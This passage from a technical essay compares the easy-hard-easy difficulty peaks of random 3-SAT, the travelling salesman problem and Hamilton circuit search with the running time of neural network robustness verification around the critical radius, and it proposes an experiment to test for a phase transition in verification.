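solutions. The average falls below one at 1,558 clauses, a ratio of about 5.19, so almost all formulas well above that ratio are unsatisfiable. The actual change comes earlier, near a ratio of 4.27.

Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, located the crossover point by solving about 10,000 formulas at most settings. Half of the formulas were satisfiable at a clause-to-variable ratio of 4.55 with 20 variables and at 4.27 with 200. The change was also sharper with more variables. With 20 variables, raising the ratio from 4.40 to 4.85 lowered the satisfiable share from 60% to 36%. With 240 variables, raising it from 4.25 to 4.29 lowered the share from 53% to 43%, a drop about five times as steep.

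### The easy-hard-easy curve

In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor looked for the hard instances of several NP-complete problems. One was deciding whether a graph has a Hamilton circuit, a route that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. They varied the average number of links per node, generated 20 random graphs per setting, and ran a backtracking search on each graph. Sparse graphs almost never had a circuit and dense ones almost always did. The search took longest where the probability of a circuit fell to almost zero. Some runs reached a preset limit, so the plotted averages understate the peak, as averages do in verification when runs time out.

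Cheeseman and colleagues saw similar peaks for graph colouring and satisfiability, but they could produce hard satisfiability problems only by translating hard colouring problems. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) showed in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* that random formulas can be hard if the generator and its parameters are right. They used the generator described above and a Davis–Putnam procedure, which gives a variable a value, works out which other values must follow, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. The procedure's running time peaked at a ratio of about 4.3, close to where half of the formulas were satisfiable.

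Crawford and Auton measured the height of the peak with Tableau, an improved solver of this type. They counted branch points, where the solver tried both values of a variable. The table gives the averages over 1,000 formulas.

| Variables | At the crossover | At a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 1,268 | 8.3 |
| 300 | 44,646 | 24 |

The search tree doubles in size with every 19.5 extra variables at the crossover, and with every 68 at a ratio of 10. Below the crossover, Crawford and Auton tried a million 200-variable formulas at each of several ratios from 1.8 to 3.0. Even the hardest of these needed far fewer branch points than the easiest unsatisfiable formula near the crossover, which took 305.

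A formula with few clauses is easy because it has so many solutions that the solver quickly finds one. A formula with many clauses is also easy, because assigning a few variables usually produces a contradiction and the solver can abandon most branches early. Formulas in between are hard because solutions are rare and many partial assignments don't produce a contradiction until they are nearly complete.

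### Refutations above the threshold

Experiments suggest that, as random formulas grow, the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable becomes a jump at one fixed ratio of clauses to variables. This was still a conjecture in 1998, when Beame, Karp and colleagues summarised what was known in *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF Formulas*. Friedgut had proved that the change becomes abrupt, but not that its position stays fixed as the number of variables grows. For 3-SAT, other proofs placed it between 3.003 and 4.598. In 2015, Ding, Sly and Sun proved the conjecture for all sufficiently large clause lengths and confirmed the position that physicists had predicted. Their theorem does not cover clauses of length three, so the value near 4.27 for 3-SAT rests on experiments and calculations from statistical physics.

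On the unsatisfiable side, difficulty depends on the length of a refutation, a proof that a formula has no solution. Resolution proofs use a single rule, which derives "A or B" from "x is true, or A" and "x is false, or B". A proof is complete when it derives an empty clause. The search tree of a Davis–Putnam solver converts into a resolution proof no longer than the tree, so the solver must take a long time if every resolution proof of the formula is long.

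Chvátal and Szemerédi proved that refutations are exponentially long at any fixed ratio above the threshold. Beame and colleagues worked out how the length depends on the ratio. For n variables and a ratio r, they proved that almost every random 3-SAT formula has

- a refutation no longer than about 2^(a × n/r)
- no resolution refutation shorter than about 2^(b × n/r^(4+γ)), for any small γ > 0,

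where a and b are constants that do not depend on n or r. Both exponents fall as r rises, so refutations get shorter, but only gradually. Beame and colleagues conclude that the threshold is not an isolated point of difficulty. Proofs just above it are the longest, but proofs at twice the threshold are still exponential in n.

### Matching the ratio to the radius

A solution of a formula corresponds to a counterexample. A small radius leaves little room for a counterexample, so it corresponds to a formula with many clauses.

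| | Random 3-SAT | Robustness query |
|---|---|---|
| Over-constrained side | high ratio | small radius |
| Verdict there | UNSAT, by a short refutation | UNSAT (robust), by a short proof |
| Under-constrained side | low ratio | large radius |
| Verdict there | SAT, with many solutions | SAT (violated), with many counterexamples |

Increasing the radius takes verification queries from UNSAT to SAT, the reverse of the usual 3-SAT plot, where formulas go from SAT to UNSAT as the ratio of clauses to variables increases.

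The explanation for satisfiability carries over quite well to verification. Both kinds of solver can stop at the first solution on one side of the transition but must rule out every branch on the other. Luck also affects the running time of both. Among the 200-variable formulas near the crossover, the quickest run took only nine branch points, because the formula was satisfiable and the solver went almost straight to a solution.

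The two difficulty curves match less well far from their peaks. At any fixed ratio of clauses to variables, random 3-SAT refutations grow exponentially with the number of variables n, and the upper bound on their size from Beame and colleagues becomes polynomial only when the number of clauses approaches n²/log n. By contrast, a verifier's proof needs only a single bound once the slack exceeds the relaxation gap.

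The number of solutions at the turning point differs too. Crawford and Auton's 300-variable formulas at the crossover had 1,278 clauses. The formula above gives an average of about 16 quadrillion solutions for them, although half had none. A small share of formulas with enormous numbers of solutions can produce such an average, so it is a poor guide to a typical formula. But with a linear margin, a robustness query just above ε* has counterexamples only in a small region at one corner of the box.

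### Many formulas and one query

The threshold near 4.27 describes a population of random formulas, whereas ε* belongs to one network and one input. *The Constrainedness of Search* (Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues, 1996) introduced a single measure of how constrained problems are, for comparing transitions in different problem classes. This measure is also defined for an ensemble of problems, so an individual instance has no value of its own.

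If clauses are added to a single formula one at a time, it stays satisfiable until some clause rules out the last solution, and no later clause can bring a solution back. The number of clauses at that point is the real counterpart of ε*. In random 3-SAT, almost all long sequences of clauses become unsatisfiable at nearly the same ratio of clauses to variables, which is why the population of formulas has a sharp threshold.

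Critical radii are more spread out than the clause counts at which random formulas become unsatisfiable. For formulas with 240 variables, increasing the number of clauses by 0.9% near the crossover lowered the share of satisfiable formulas by ten percentage points. On the MNIST network relu_4_1024, which Bosman and colleagues tested, more than tripling the radius, from 0.012 to 0.04, lowered the share of robust inputs by 27 points.

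The change would not necessarily be sharper in larger networks. For a random network that is nearly linear, the critical radius is roughly the size of the output divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In a wide network, the output at a fixed input approximately follows a normal distribution over random draws of the weights, while the sum hardly varies. The critical radius is then proportional to the absolute value of a normal variable, whose upper quartile is 3.6 times its lower quartile. Increasing the input dimension makes all the radii smaller but leaves this ratio unchanged. The calculation is rough, and trained networks may behave differently, but it describes a simple population of networks with no sharp threshold in ε.

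### Reading the parameter from the problem

Counting a formula's clauses and variables gives their ratio without any search, as Verma (2026) notes in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*. Finding the critical radius ε*, however, requires solving queries on both sides of it, including the slowest ones.

A clause-to-variable ratio of 4.26 means that a 300-variable random formula will probably be slow to solve, but satisfiable and unsatisfiable remain about equally likely. Knowing that ε/ε* is 0.95, by contrast, answers the verification query, because the radius is below the critical one. Nobody can therefore know ε/ε* in advance, so it can be used to describe how difficulty varies but not to predict it. A quantity that is quick to compute, for example the radius divided by a first-order estimate of ε*, would be a fairer counterpart to the ratio, though it would carry the estimate's errors.

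Even for satisfiability, the ratio is a reliable guide only when the formulas are random. Verma compared formulas with almost the same ratio but very different structure. Each is based on a graph, with one variable per link and a rule at every node that fixes whether an odd or even number of its links are true. Every link touches two nodes, so the count of true links, summed over all nodes, must be even. Verma chose rules that require an odd sum, which makes every formula unsatisfiable.

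How hard this is to prove depends on the graph. A ladder graph is easy to cut into pieces, and short proofs exist. An expander, a sparse graph without bottlenecks, requires exponentially long resolution proofs. With about 60 variables, the solver Glucose produced these median numbers of conflicts, or contradictions reached during the search:

| Formula | Clauses per variable | Median conflicts |
|---|---|---|
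| Expander | 2.67 | 5,550 |
| Ladder | about 2.67 | 117 |
| Random, unsatisfiable | 6 | 43.5 |

The larger expander formulas were also harder than the ladder ones for five other solvers. All the graph-based formulas are unsatisfiable at a ratio where a large random formula would almost certainly be satisfiable, so the ratio mispredicts satisfiability as well as difficulty.

The transition persists in formulas with milder structure. In *Phase Transition and Network Structure in Realistic SAT Problems*, Kambhampati and Liu (2013) generated two kinds of formulas, one in which some variables recur much more often than others and one in which the variables form loosely connected groups. Both had a transition at lower clause-to-variable ratios than uniformly random formulas. Crawford and Auton also warn against comparing the ratio of a structured problem, such as scheduling, with the random 3-SAT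 threshold. Trained networks are highly structured, so there is little reason to expect a single number to mark the hard region across networks.

### A search space that changes size

Experiments on random 3-SAT usually fix the number of variables and vary the number of clauses. With 300 variables, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments at every clause-to-variable ratio. In a radius sweep, the search space grows with the radius, because a larger box makes more neurons unstable and each unstable neuron adds an on-off choice. The equivalent in 3-SAT would be to add variables while lowering the ratio.

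In Crawford and Auton's experiments, formulas with 900 variables at a clause-to-variable ratio of 10 took an average of 9,799 branch points, more than the 7,477 for formulas with 250 variables at the crossover. A sweep that changes size and ratio together could therefore be misleading, because the slowest formulas may lie far from the threshold, and a radius sweep carries the same risk.

Changing the threshold while keeping the region fixed, as in the Katz tolerance experiment, is more like adding or removing clauses over a fixed set of variables.

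### Optimisation problems with a bound

A robustness query is also an optimisation problem turned into a yes-or-no question. The problem is to minimise either the distance to a misclassified input or the margin over a fixed region. In their warmstarting work, Bosman and colleagues wrote the second form, up to a change of sign, as a mixed-integer program and compared its optimal value with zero.

The travelling salesman problem has the same form. The optimisation version is to find the shortest tour that visits every city in a given set and returns to the start. The yes-or-no version is to decide whether a tour of length at most l exists. For a fixed set of cities, the answer changes once, from no to yes, when l reaches the length of the shortest tour. Like ε*, that length is unknown until someone solves the problem.

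Gent and Walsh (1996), in *The TSP phase transition*, measured how hard it is to decide whether a tour of length at most l exists. They placed between 6 and 30 cities at random in a square, varied l, and solved 1,000 sets of cities at each setting by branch and bound. With 18 or more cities, the median number of search nodes peaked where half of the sets had a tour that short. With 6 or 12 cities, the median was never large. Problems with a large l were easy because many tours met the bound, and those with a very small l were easy because the solver could quickly rule out most tours.

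The plots for the travelling salesman problem combine many sets of cities, but this barely blurs the peak because the shortest tours have similar lengths. For 30 cities on a square of side 1,000, the shortest tour averaged 4,590, with a standard deviation of 283, or 6% of the average. For 6 cities, the standard deviation was 17% of the average. A bound near the average is therefore close to the optimum for most large sets. Critical radii vary much more between images, so the same kind of plot would blur the peak in verification.

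The peak did not depend on placing cities at random. Gent and Walsh also drew 1,000 random sets of 24 state capitals from the 48 contiguous US states and found a similar curve, although the transition came at a lower value of their scaled tour length and the search typically took longer.

They also tried simulated annealing, a randomised search that gradually improves a tour but sometimes accepts a worse one. Like an adversarial attack, it can find a solution but cannot prove that none exists. The computation it needed grew rapidly as l decreased towards the boundary from the soluble side. This is the closest parallel in that study to attacks that succeed far above ε* and struggle just above it.

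Gent and Walsh use the peak to explain why optimisation is hard. When lengths are whole numbers, a solver proving that a tour of length 4,590 is the shortest must show that a tour of that length exists and that none of length 4,589 does. These questions lie on either side of the boundary. Computing ε* to a given precision also requires answering one question on each side of the boundary.

*On the Hardness of Decision and Optimisation Problems* (Slaney and Thiébaux, 1998) derives an expression for the difficulty of the yes-or-no question from the difficulty of the optimisation problem and the distance between the bound and the optimum. The expression predicted the difficulty of Blocks World problems, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks, much more accurately than earlier accounts. In verification, the distance between the bound and the optimum would be the difference between ε and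 ε*, or the slack if the region is fixed.

This relationship may help predict how hard ε* is to compute. *Estimating the Hardness of Optimisation* (Thiébaux, Slaney and Kilby, 2000) estimates the effort of finding an optimum from the effort of solving yes-or-no questions with bounds some way from it. A few percent of the full computation was enough for an estimate within a small factor. A verifier could similarly time queries at radii well away from ε* before deciding whether to compute it precisely. Timeouts and uneven search trees might make the estimate unreliable on real networks.

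However, the features linked to difficulty vary between optimisation problems. *Backbones in Optimization and Approximation* (2001), by Slaney and Walsh, studies the backbone, the part of a solution that all optimal solutions share. In graph colouring, problems with larger backbones were harder, as in yes-or-no problems. In the travelling salesman problem and Blocks World, backbone size correlated weakly and negatively with difficulty. So although finding a shortest tour and finding a critical radius are both optimisation problems, different features may make them hard.

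The problems also match only partly in form. Increasing the radius enlarges the box, whereas raising the bound on tour length doesn't change the set of possible tours. The second optimisation problem is a closer parallel in this respect because its region is fixed and the threshold is on the margin.

### Peaks that move or have another cause

The threshold in random 3-SAT is a property of the formulas, but running times also depend on the solver. Some random formulas well below the threshold are almost certainly satisfiable and still take a Davis–Putnam procedure exponential time. In 2003, Coarfa and colleagues fixed the ratio of clauses to variables and increased the number of variables to find where the median running time starts to grow exponentially. This happened below the threshold for both GRASP, near a ratio of 3.8, and CPLEX, a general-purpose optimisation solver, near 3.

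Rare slow instances also depend on the solver. In an earlier experiment, Gent and Walsh found under-constrained formulas that were harder than any near the threshold. Their solver chose variables in an essentially random order fixed in advance. Crawford and Auton looked for such formulas with Tableau, which chooses each variable according to the current state of the search, and found none among the million formulas at each ratio. They think the slow runs came from poor choices of variables, although hard cases might reappear in larger formulas.

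The travelling salesman experiments also produced occasional very slow runs at generous bounds, where the median run was almost trivial. Gent and Walsh attribute these slow runs to bad decisions early in the search. The tilted ten-input network behaves similarly just above ε*, where a depth-first search can need ten splits or about a thousand. According to *Randomness and Structure*, a survey chapter on random problems, extremely variable running times in other search problems led researchers to develop solvers that restart with new random choices.

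Difficulty can also peak in a problem that never changes from solvable to unsolvable. Cheeseman and colleagues found such a peak in the optimisation version of the travelling salesman problem, which always has a solution because some tour must be the shortest. They kept the average cost of travel between cities at 10 and varied the standard deviation. When the costs were nearly equal, many tours tied for shortest, so finding one was easy. When the costs varied widely, the solver had to consider only the cheapest connections. In between, many tours were almost equally good, and the solver had to examine a large number of them.

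Their Hamilton circuit experiments support the same point, because search effort still peaked when they generated only graphs certain to contain a circuit. For some search methods, the easy-hard-easy pattern remains even when every instance has the same number of solutions. The likely cause there is a change in the size of the smallest unsolvable part of the problem, which determines how soon the solver can abandon a bad branch.

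A peak in a radius sweep is weak evidence about ε* unless the experiment also locates ε* for the same input. The peak could come from a loose relaxation, a poor splitting order or an attack that fails over some range of radii. Running several verifiers on the same queries would help, since a peak that stays at ε* for all of them is less likely to come from one solver's design.

### Testing for a transition in verification

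Cheeseman and colleagues conjectured that every NP-complete problem has at least one parameter with a critical value around which the hard instances cluster. Neural network verification is NP-complete, so the conjecture would cover it. But the conjecture does not identify the parameter, and even if it is correct, the radius may be the wrong parameter for a population of networks.

A brief search found no study that tests for a phase transition in neural network verification, but the search was too narrow to show that none exists. The difficulty measures from Troxell and colleagues, which can be computed without a complete verifier, could be candidate parameters for such a transition. Troxell and colleagues have not shown that queries change abruptly from robust to violated, or from fast to slow, at a particular value of any of these measures.

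An experiment could test this idea by training many networks at each of several sizes and computing critical radii for the same images. If the networks have a threshold like that of random 3-SAT, the share of robust queries should fall more steeply with radius as network size increases, once the radii for each size are divided by the median critical radius for that size. Median running time should also peak near the radius where half of the queries are robust. If the critical radii stay as spread out as the calculation for random networks suggests, there would be no such threshold, but each query's running time could still peak sharply at its own ε*.
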